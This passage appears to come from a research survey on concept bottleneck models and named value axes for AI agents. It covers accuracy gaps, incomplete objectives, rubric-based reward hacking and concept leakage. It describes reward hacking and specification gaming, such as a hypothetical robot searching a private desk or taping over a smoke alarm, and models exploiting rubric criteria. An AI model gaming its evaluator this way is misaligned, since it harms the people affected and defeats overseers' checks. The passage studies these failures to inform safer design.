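| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 200 bird species | 77.11% | 73.41% | +3.70 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues, ImageNet | 71.95% | 76.13% | −4.18 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues, 365 kinds of place | 43.68% | 48.56% | −4.88 |
| Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, film reviews | 94.07% | 94.62% | −0.55 |
| Tapli and colleagues, 365 kinds of place, older encoder | 35.44% | 47.33% | −11.89 |
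| Tapli and colleagues, ImageNet100, older encoder | 85.47% | 91.30% | −5.83 |
| Tapli and colleagues, ImageNet100, strongest encoder | 96.14% | 96.56% | −0.42 |

These differences don't all measure the same thing. The bird result comes from the wider bottleneck and uses the species-wide labels. In the same study, models with one number per concept reached 67.1% when the numbers had to be 0 or 1 and 73.0% when they could lie in between. The 73.0% is almost the same as the unrestricted network's result.

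Part of the accuracy loss on ImageNet comes from limiting the number of weights. When Oikarinen and colleagues applied the same limit to a network without concepts, its accuracy fell to 74.35%, so the concepts account for only the remaining 2.4 points of the loss. On Places365, their bottleneck model was 5 points more accurate than the weight-limited network.

The result for film reviews depends on a step that uses the correct answers to adjust the concept labels. Before training, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a class other than the review's own. If "excellent acting" is a concept for positive reviews, then a negative review that praises the acting gets a score of zero for it. Without this step, accuracy was 90.12%, and the gap was 4.5 points instead of about half a point. The finished model isn't given the correct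 answers, but it has learned concepts that partly reflect whether a review is positive or negative, much as the bird models learned attributes that identify the species.

Tapli and colleagues found a more basic problem in many recent bottlenecks, including the label-free ones. If g and f are both linear, each multiplies its input by a table of weights, and the two multiplications combine into one:

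output = F(Gx) = (FG)x

With enough concepts, this single table can do anything an unrestricted linear classifier can, regardless of what the concepts are called. Linear bottlenecks scored above 85% on ImageNet100 even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. With a non-linear step added to g, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. *Clarity* (2026) also reports that models can stay accurate while their concepts are substantially wrong. A small accuracy gap is therefore encouraging only if the model fails when its concepts are replaced with nonsense.

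Studies outside the standard benchmarks still find that concept bottlenecks reduce performance. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that assesses pain from the faces of sheep, using eight concepts from a facial pain scale. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.524, compared with 0.578 and 0.609 for two models without the bottleneck. Each gap is around one standard deviation of the results across test rounds, so its exact size is uncertain. The average accuracy on the concepts was 80%, but two common states dominated the data, so this figure is a poor measure of how well the model recognizes the rarer signs that matter most for detecting pain.

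### Whether the trade-off is real

One reason to expect a real trade-off is that a large enough unrestricted network can compute anything a bottleneck model can, including f(g(x)) itself. With unlimited data and perfect training, it would never do worse, and it would do better whenever the input contained useful information that the concepts missed. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that in practice concept sets almost always miss something, and that automatic concept lists have not solved this, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

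If Rudin is right that interpretable models need not be less accurate, the same gaps may instead mean that someone chose the wrong concepts or measured them badly. Readable concepts would make such mistakes easier to find and correct, as in the electrical grid project. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because researchers fix the concepts and data in advance and then compare the models once.

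Data are also never unlimited. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case with k concepts and d input variables, where the output depends on the input only through the concepts. They compared how far each model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error when there is a large but finite amount of data:

excess error with bottleneck ÷ excess error without ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) ÷ (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

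Here σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of random noise in the output labels and the concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input variables, and output labels four times as noisy as concept labels, the right-hand side is (0.04 + 1) ÷ 5, or about 0.21, so the bottleneck would have at most about a fifth of the excess error. It has less to learn because it can ignore input patterns that don't affect the concepts. The knee results fit this analysis, since a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the x-rays did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them.

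The logical argument is right about what happens as data and computing power grow, and Rudin's is right about projects with limited data and experts who know what to look for. The evidence suggests that concept bottleneck models lose little or no accuracy when a task meets several conditions.

The most important condition is that the concepts contain the information needed to predict the output. Arthritis grades meet this condition almost by definition, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. No comparable list defines a street or a kitchen, and the accuracy gaps for classifying places are among the largest in the table. Removing concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an independent bottleneck with only 22 of the bird concepts reached 47.6% accuracy.

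The predictor must also be able to combine the concepts correctly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built an artificial task in which the correct answer was "yes" if exactly one of two concepts was true. The concepts fully determine the answer, yet bottlenecks with a linear predictor scored about 51%, no better than guessing, while an ordinary network scored 99%. A household robot would face this problem if its owner wanted the curtains open by day and closed at night. No weighted sum of "curtains open" and "dark outside" gives both good situations a higher value than both bad ones. The designer already has the right axes, so the remedy is to change the rule that combines them.

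The encoder has to be good enough to detect the concepts. On ImageNet100, changing both the encoder and the model that supplied the concept scores shrank the accuracy gap from nearly 6 points to less than half a point. This is encouraging for designers, because encoders are likely to keep improving. But ImageNet100 is an easy task for the strongest encoder, and both models were already near the maximum score. The gap may not shrink as much on a hard task such as recognising places.

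### When the output is an evaluation

In all these studies, a model predicts a label that already exists. An evaluative state guides an agent's choices, so the accuracy figures mean something different when applied to such a state.

The first difference is that the correct answer may depend partly on the designer. A bird's species doesn't depend on anyone's list of attributes, but a household robot's owner partly decides what counts as a good evening, and might decide that it consists of safety, company and quiet. The task then resembles grading knees by an agreed list of signs, and the bottleneck loses no accuracy because the list defines the target. But if the owner has forgotten something important, no independent label will reveal it. To measure any loss of accuracy, the designer needs separate judgements of whole situations to compare with the model's evaluations.

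It is also more important for an agent to rank its options correctly than to score them exactly. If an evaluator rates every action 0.2 too low, its average error is large, but the agent still picks the same action it would with a perfect evaluator. A small error can matter much more if it puts a harmful action ahead of a harmless one.

The biggest difference is that an agent searches for high scores, while a classifier labels whatever images it receives. The agent picks the action that its evaluator rates highest, and that action is more likely than others to be overrated. Suppose a robot compares 100 equally good actions, and its evaluations have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action with the highest score will be overrated by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.15 if there are only 10 actions, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse.

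Errors can also be systematic. An evaluator might be almost perfect on 99 actions but give a very high score to taping over the smoke alarm, because this makes the house quieter and the safety scorer doesn't detect the tape. The evaluator would be 99% reliable on a test of randomly chosen actions, yet the robot would tape over the alarm whenever it could. An unrestricted evaluator can make the same kind of mistake, so this doesn't favour either design, but a difference of 3 or 5 points on a benchmark is a poor guide to which evaluator is safer to optimise.

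Finally, an agent's own actions can bring it into situations unlike those in its training data. Koh and colleagues tested image classifiers under a change of this kind. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background during training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network was wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint bottleneck 48.2%, an advantage much larger than the accuracy the bottleneck lost on the original photographs. Many species share each concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the bottleneck was less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to give this protection, so a designer would have to test the chosen axes on the kinds of change the agent is likely to meet.

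## What happens when the list of axes is incomplete

A concept bottleneck model loses little accuracy if its concepts contain the information needed to predict the output. An evaluative state has to meet the same requirement, but a gap in its axes can do more damage because an agent acts on its evaluations and can keep choosing situations that the axes do not capture.

### What completeness means

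A set of concepts is complete for a task if someone who knows their values would learn nothing more about the right answer from the original input. In symbols:

I(Y; X | C) = 0

Y is the target, X is the input and C is the set of concepts. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning X reduces a person's uncertainty about Y. The bar means that the person already knows C. Espinosa Zarlenga uses a slightly looser version, in which the quantity only has to be close to zero.

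For the household robot, Y might be whether the owner is content with the evening, X a full recording of it, and C the scores for safety, curiosity and company. Suppose the robot explores the attic at six o'clock on half of its evenings and at midnight on the other half. The scores are the same either way, but the owner is content when the robot explores at six and upset when it explores at midnight. The scores alone therefore leave one bit of uncertainty about whether the owner is content. The recording shows the time and removes that uncertainty, so I(Y; X | C) is one bit and the list of axes is incomplete.

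Completeness depends on the target, since a list that is complete for preventing burglaries may not be complete for keeping the owner content. It also depends on the input. If the recording didn't show the time, it couldn't explain the owner's mood either, and the formula would give zero. A result of zero therefore means only that the axes keep all the relevant information the sensors picked up. They may still miss things that matter.

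Mutual information is hard to estimate when the input is complicated. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use accuracy instead:

completeness score = (best accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) ÷ (accuracy of the full model − chance)

Suppose a full model judges 90% of evenings correctly, 80% using only the three scores, and guessing gives 50%. The completeness score is then (80 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.75. Yeh and colleagues measure the accuracy from concept scores alone by training a small network to turn the scores back into the full model's internal activations, then running the rest of the model on the result.

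The score can fall sharply when one concept is missing. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which every concept is true or false with equal probability, and the answer depends on whether the number of true concepts is odd. The score is 1 with all the concepts but drops to 0 if the list contains only 99 of 100, because no method can then do better than guessing.

A high completeness score can also hide a serious gap. Suppose a full evaluator judges 95% of situations correctly and one restricted to the listed axes judges 94%, with chance again at 50%. The score is 44 ÷ 45, or about 0.98. If the missing percentage point consists of situations where someone's privacy is at stake, an agent could still violate privacy every day.

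### From a wrong prediction to a wrong action

An agent with a missing axis may act against whatever the designer left out, whereas a predictor with a missing concept only loses accuracy, as Espinosa Zarlenga's bird classifiers did with 22 concepts.

With the weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the household robot preferred exploring the attic to locking the windows. Suppose it can also search a resident's desk.

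| Action | Safety | Curiosity | Company | Total | Privacy | Total with privacy at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the attic | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Search the desk | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | −1 | 0.33 |

Without a privacy axis, the robot searches the desk rather than the attic. Both would satisfy its curiosity equally, but the attic scores lower on safety because climbing is risky. The only drawback of searching the desk is the loss of privacy, so the robot gives it no penalty.

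Adding a privacy axis with a weight of 0.3 lowers the desk's total to 0.33, so the robot goes to the attic. The weights now sum to 1.3, but dividing them all by 1.3 would not change the order. Any privacy weight above 0.07 would send the robot to the attic.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) expresses the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. The omission changes which of two actions is best only if the missing part favours the other action by more than the training reward favours the first. Here the missing part differs by 0.3 and the training reward by only 0.07. If every available action affected privacy equally, the robot would not need the privacy axis. A designer therefore needs to list only the things that matter and that the agent's choices can affect.

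### Why optimisation drives omitted attributes down

The desk could be an unlucky case, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain assumptions the harm is systematic. Their model describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about, and it assumes the following:

- The person's utility increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them.
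- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes and increases with each one it includes.
- The robot keeps improving its objective until it approaches the highest achievable value.

Suppose the robot settles in a state where privacy, which its objective omits, is still above its minimum. Even with no hostility to privacy, it could raise its objective by reducing privacy a little and spending the freed resources on something the objective includes, such as curiosity. So it had not reached the maximum. The same argument applies to every omitted attribute, so if the robot settles anywhere, all of them must be at their minimum.

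Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the values start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, it might first reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But revenue and engagement can still rise, so the system continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and the total falls to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, optimising any pair of attributes eventually left utility below its starting point.

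Their main theorem gives two conditions under which utility can fall below any level. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the states that reach it within the resource constraint form a compact set.) This can hold when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

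Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the second condition may not hold. In his example, two features x and y, such as happiness and beauty, can't fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Utility is x + y, but the agent maximises only x and ends at about (4.25, 0). If it starts at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so the incomplete objective does some good. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though an incomplete objective can do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

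Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, full optimisation leaves things worse than at the start. A designer can test for this by asking the owner whether any house with no privacy, however safe and interesting, would be better than the current one. If the answer is no, leaving privacy out is dangerous. The result concerns the long run, so it does not establish how soon the harm would begin.

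Adding the missing axis may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose objectives include every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In its example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The household robot has the same problem if its privacy weight is only 0.05, because the desk then scores 0.58, still more than the attic. The paper proves that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. A complete list does at least guarantee that, under full optimisation, no attribute could improve further without another getting worse.

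### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes help, one of which is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If its objective matches the person's utility with those attributes held constant, any gain for the robot is an equal gain for the person. But it is hard to build a robot that avoids affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

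The other change is to let the person replace the objective at regular intervals. This is guaranteed to help only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to improve its objective. If the robot can destroy a lot of privacy for a tiny gain in curiosity, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. With an efficient robot, the person should list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resources. Small improvements in the objective will then also improve the person's utility, and the person can choose a new list before the robot has changed the world too much.

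Combining the two changes gives the best result. In each round, the person lists only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant. In the recommendation example, an attribute at 2 is three times as sensitive as one at 6, so the system would first give up some well-being for revenue. Repeating this brings all four attributes to 5, the best possible state, and the objective never includes more than two attributes.

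The person needs to know all four attributes and how they currently compare. These remedies help someone who can't communicate everything they care about at once, but not someone who has never thought of privacy. The proofs also require that the robot does not obstruct changes to its objective.

This applies whether or not the axes have names. A learned evaluator that does not respond to privacy leaves it just as exposed as a hand-specified list that omits it, so the theorem is a reason to prefer whichever design omits less.

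### Whether one overall score is worse than several

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that every evaluation system omits something and that a single overall score omits the most. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the designer wanted. Wang and Huang assume that quality has N dimensions, that the evaluation covers only K of them, that training makes the agent respond to the evaluation, and that the agent has limited effort to divide. The agent then behaves as if it used these weights:

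weight on an evaluated dimension = λ × (weight in the evaluation) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)

weight on any other dimension = (1 − λ) × (true weight)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real goals. Suppose safety and privacy each have a true weight of 0.5, the evaluation gives safety a weight of 0.5 but omits privacy, and λ is 0.8. The agent's weights are then 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for privacy. If quality grows with the square root of effort, an agent with 26 hours to spend gives 25 to safety and 1 to privacy. Under the true weights, the best division is 13 hours each.

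Wang and Huang add that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because tools can go wrong in combination. A camera and a door lock may each work well alone, but together they could admit a stranger whom the camera mistakes for a friend. If each tool adds at least one dimension and each pair adds one more, ten tools produce at least 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions and twenty produce at least 210. An evaluation that covers three dimensions per tool would cover 55% of the dimensions for ten tools and 29% for twenty. But these percentages weight all dimensions equally. An evaluation that covers 29% could include most of the important ones, and work on an evaluated dimension may improve a related one that nobody evaluates.

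Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score gives an agent only one dimension of feedback (K = 1) and compresses all the others as much as possible. This is their reply to the objection that one learned score could judge an agent's entire behaviour without listing any dimensions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly attributes much reward hacking to collapsing complex objectives into a single number.

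Wang and Huang's model shows that a single score can direct an agent's effort correctly across many dimensions. They define the designer's true objective as a weighted sum of all N dimensions. An agent that received exactly this sum as its score would divide its effort perfectly. The agent couldn't tell from this score how much of the total came from privacy, but it wouldn't need to, because searching someone's desk would lower the score by the right amount. How well the agent divides its effort depends on how many dimensions affect the score and whether each does so at the right rate.

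Designers who use several named scores usually add them up before training, so the scores are still compressed into one number. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes adding scores as standard practice for rewards based on a rubric, a list of named criteria for judging an answer. It also notes that an answer can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones.

Whether training produces a good overall score is therefore an empirical question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer medical questions, with another model as the judge. In every row of the table, the judge gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The results are scores on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a test that uses criteria written by doctors.

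| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The judge gave one number in all four cases, so the number of outputs can't explain why the results differ by up to 12 points. Showing the judge named criteria improved the results by about 8 points when there was no reference answer and by about 4 when there was one. HealthBench itself uses named criteria, which may favour models that learned from similar lists. Across their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues got the best overall results from a single mark given by a judge that saw the criteria, ahead of a fixed weighted sum of separate verdicts.

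These criteria were specific to each question. Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they used one fixed list of general criteria, such as concision and correctness, for every question, because the list missed particular requirements and common mistakes. An agent's named axes are usually a fixed list of this kind, so the experiment supports them less than it first appears to.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what can happen when a model optimises an incomplete list. They trained a language model on medical questions using named criteria and a fairly reliable judge, then asked three stronger models to compare its answers with those of the original model. Given the criteria, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the criteria they preferred the original model's answers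 on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored higher for coverage of relevant content (+1.07) but lower for accuracy (−0.85), relevance (−1.10) and especially concision (−2.91).

About 90% of the weight in these lists went to things an answer should contain, and about 9% to faults it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because people can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. Designers of value axes may face the same difficulty, since "curiosity" comes to mind more readily than "does not read other people's letters". The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and all the judges were language models.

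In this case, an overall judgement caught faults that the named criteria missed. But the trained model had not optimised against that judgement, and might have found weaknesses in it too if it had. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewards based on criteria were less prone to over-optimisation than overall ones. Gunjal and colleagues also found that criteria improved judges of every size but helped small ones most. A designer with a weak evaluator therefore has more to gain from specifying criteria. A strong evaluator is useful for finding what those criteria omit.

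### Whether a list of values can be complete

A finite list of human values can be complete by definition if its single axis is "how good this is, all things considered". The claim that no finite list can be complete, which people often make, is more plausible for axes that a designer can define and score separately. Even then it depends on the task, since a short list can be enough for grading arthritis.

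*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts. A contract can't cover every circumstance, so it relies partly on people following rules it doesn't mention. A cleaner knows not to read the letters on a desk even if nobody has forbidden it. The paper concludes that gaps in a reward function are fundamental, not just a result of poor engineering, and that AI systems will need a similar ability to recognise what a community considers wrong. A designer could try to build in this ability as one broad named axis with a learned scorer. Such an axis might stop an agent from reading the letters, but its scorer would have to learn a great deal.

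The comparison is a good reason to expect gaps in any list for a general-purpose agent, but it doesn't prove that the gaps are serious. Designers sometimes shorten a list on purpose, as Zhang and colleagues did when they cut ten human values to seven for their household agent.

Supporters of named axes can reply that a list doesn't have to start complete, because people can extend it when they find a gap. If the owner finds the robot going through the desk, the designer can add a privacy axis that evening. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results support this approach when the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. The approach works less well if the damage is permanent or nobody sees it. Wang and Huang observe that when developers fix one form of reward hacking, another tends to appear on an unmonitored dimension.

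Some gaps are easier to find than others. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that corrects a hand-written reward function using people's preferences. The method assumes that any errors are optimistic, meaning that they make bad behaviour look good. In a small grid world where the error was pessimistic, the method still came close to the best behaviour but needed more feedback. One likely reason is that an agent tries what it overrates, so people see the mistake. A robot with no axis for the owner's enjoyment of music may never play any, and the owner may not realise that it could.

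Designers can also look for gaps before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a list of criteria before a model can exploit them. Named axes have an advantage because an owner who reads "safety, curiosity and company" can see that privacy is missing before the robot acts. Developers can correct a learned evaluator with new examples, but only after someone thinks to test how it responds to a robot at an open desk.

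## When a named axis carries more information than its name says

Leakage occurs when the value of a named axis or concept carries information beyond what its definition covers. If a list of axes omits something that affects the final judgement, training can encode it in the values of the listed axes. Suppose the household robot's safety score is 0.80 on evenings when the resident is home and 0.78 when the resident is away. Both values mean "safe", and a person reading the robot's log would treat them as the same, but any later component that can distinguish them can also detect whether the resident is home.

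How much this matters depends on how the robot uses the score. In a weighted sum with a weight of 0.5 on safety, a difference of 0.02 moves the total by 0.01, which will rarely change a choice. A neural network that takes the scores as input can apply any rule, such as searching the desk only when safety is below 0.79. The robot would then search the desk only when the resident was out, and every safety score in its log would still indicate a safe house.

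### Two forms of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, sort leakage by what the extra information is about. Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's value for it, Y is the target, and I is again mutual information in bits.

- **Interconcept leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The model's values for two concepts reveal more about each other than the true values do. If the robot's company score depends on whether the resident is home, the second digit of the safety score now helps to predict it.
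- **Concepts-task leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The model's value for a concept reveals more about the target than the true value does. If the owner's opinion of the evening depends on having been there, the second digit helps to predict that too.

Some overlap between concepts is normal, since large birds tend to have large wings. Only overlap beyond that in the true values counts as leakage.

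Parisini and colleagues give a medical example where this extra information would be dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that doctors read off a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover. The model may therefore learn to encode signs of spread in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to how the tumour looks.

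### One concept doing the work of ten

The first clear evidence came from the knee x-rays and ten arthritis-grading concepts that Koh and colleagues had used. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottleneck models with a single concept each. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the radiologists' own value for that concept. The table gives the typical error, measured in grades.

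| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle with true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model, which learns its concepts and its output together, beat the oracle on every concept, by 0.11 to 0.36. It did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so a unit named after a single sign of arthritis must have carried much of the information the other nine would have supplied.

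A model might beat the oracle without leakage. A radiologist's value is a whole number, while a model can predict 1.6, and the extra precision may still be about bone spurs. That could explain why the independent model, whose training does not reward storing information about the grade, also beat the oracle on some concepts, though never by more than 0.05.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a given unit. On the bird photographs, the unit for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the unit for leg colour did not respond to the legs. This also happened with independent training, so a scorer can respond to the wrong part of an image even when it has not been trained on the final target. They caution that saliency methods may not suit these models, and they tentatively concluded that independent training may be the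 only version of the method that works as intended.

### Concepts that should have been useless

Joint training rewards leakage, because extra information in the concept units improves the output. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage persists even when the concepts are trained first, without reference to the target, so that training no longer rewards it.

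In one experiment, the task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, accuracy should have been 50%. The researchers trained the concept network first, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from its two outputs. The second network was right 69% of the time.

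The outputs were probabilities, and a probability of 0.02 means "no" just as 0.001 does. Which one the network gives depends on where the image lies relative to the boundary it has learned for the concept, so the probabilities carry some information about how the images are arranged. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the output for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the single direction along which the images varied most. Position along that direction was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

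Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test with the digits 3 and 4 and got 67.3% accuracy. When they rounded each probability to yes or no, accuracy fell to 50.5%, so rounding removed all the leakage in this test. The graded values are called soft concepts, and the rounded ones are called hard concepts.

They also built a simpler case with four clusters of points on a plane, two above a line and two below it. The concept is which side of the line a point is on, and the target is chosen so that knowing the side doesn't help predict it. But the clusters lie at different distances from the line, and a soft score varies with distance. A classifier given the soft score was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for one given the hard score. The robot's 0.80 and 0.78 are like two clusters on the same side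 of the line.

Concepts can leak information even when they have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images and treated the side of each boundary an image fell on as a concept. They then used these concepts to predict whether images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 showed an odd or even number.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft values |
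|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Good performance doesn't show that the names describe what matters, just as it didn't for the nonsense concepts that Tapli and colleagues tried. The hard column is another reason for caution, because a long enough list of yes-or-no answers identifies an image fairly well whatever the questions are.

### A missing concept hidden in two others

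Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent random numbers, x, y and z. The concepts were whether each number is positive, and the target was whether at least two are positive. The model received inputs computed from all three numbers, but concept labels only for x and y.

With only the true labels for x and y, accuracy can't exceed 75%. The two labels agree half the time, which settles the answer. When they disagree, the answer depends entirely on z and is a coin toss. Mahinpei and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. In a quarter of such pairs, the answer is a coin toss for both cases, so they tie, and the best AUC is 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875. A network that received the true labels reached exactly this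 figure.

The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999. Its bottleneck had only two units, named for x and y, so the information about z must have passed through them. Each unit predicted whether z was positive with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The units also predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so a designer who checked only whether each unit matched its name would have found little wrong.

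Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed unit to hold the missing information, but it didn't reliably capture z. Its AUC for z averaged 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across training runs, and the two named units still carried information about z. In some runs the unnamed unit also picked up information about x and y. The training objective doesn't reward putting each piece of information in its own unit, and the output is equally good either way.

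Another remedy is to force the units to be uncorrelated, a technique called concept whitening. Mahinpei and colleagues tried it on digits from 1 to 6, where the target was whether the digit is less than 4. They aligned one dimension of the network with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but none with "is a 3". The dimensions passed the standard tests of purity, but a small network could still predict any of the three concepts from any single dimension with more than 95% accuracy.

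There are two reasons for this. First, the standard tests reduce each dimension to a single number, while later layers can read a whole grid of values. Second, zero correlation rules out only linear relationships. For instance, if a number's distribution is symmetric around zero, the number has no correlation with its square, even though it determines the square completely.

Whitening also gave a misleading picture of which concepts mattered. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" are equally important for deciding whether a digit is less than 4, but their final-layer weights were 0.874 and 0.056. Anyone who read those weights as an explanation would have concluded that the model barely used "is a 2".

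### What rounding costs

Hard concepts block the main way extra information gets through, but they also discard the model's confidence. Lockhart and colleagues constructed a case in which one class consists of points whose concept is impossible to determine. A model with hard concepts was right 51.9% of the time, because hard concepts removed the uncertainty that identified that class.

To solve this, they switched off random parts of the concept network, took a yes-or-no answer, repeated this many times, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. Accuracy on the ambiguous case rose to 95.2%, while accuracy on the odd-or-even test stayed at 50.2%. When they averaged the probabilities instead of the rounded answers, accuracy on the odd-or-even test went back up to 64.9%. The share of "yes" answers is still a graded number, so it might leak information on other tasks.

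Rounding does more harm to an evaluative state than to a classifier. An agent has to compare two safe actions to pick the safer one, which it can't do if both are labelled only "safe". A designer could compromise by rounding to one decimal place, which turns both 0.80 and 0.78 into 0.8. But the same rounding turns 0.76 and 0.74 into 0.8 and 0.7, which makes the hidden signal easier to read.

### Measuring leakage

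Since accurate concepts can still leak, researchers have looked for direct measures. Parisini and colleagues define a concepts-task leakage score for each concept:

leakage score = [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] ÷ H(Y), or zero if this is negative

H(Y) is the entropy of the target, the initial uncertainty about it in bits. Suppose the robot should play music if and only if the resident is home, which is true on half of all evenings. H(Y) is then one bit. If the house is safe every evening, the true label is always "safe" and gives no information about whether to play music. But whether the safety score is 0.80 or 0.78 determines the answer completely. The leakage score is therefore (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, the highest possible, although the two safety scores differ by only 0.02. A similar score for each pair of concepts measures interconcept leakage.

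A comparison by Parisini and colleagues shows why such a measure is useful. They trained two models to recognise shapes in computer-generated images. The models differed only in how much weight training gave to the concept labels. Both predicted all the concepts and targets correctly, so replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones should have changed nothing. One model did keep its accuracy, but the other lost 67 percentage points because it had been relying on details in the predicted values that the true values lacked. It was the leakier model on both leakage scores. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

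Parisini and colleagues used the scores to look for causes of leakage. It rose when training gave little weight to the concept labels, and when the concept values could carry more information than the labels did. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a final predictor that was too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9.

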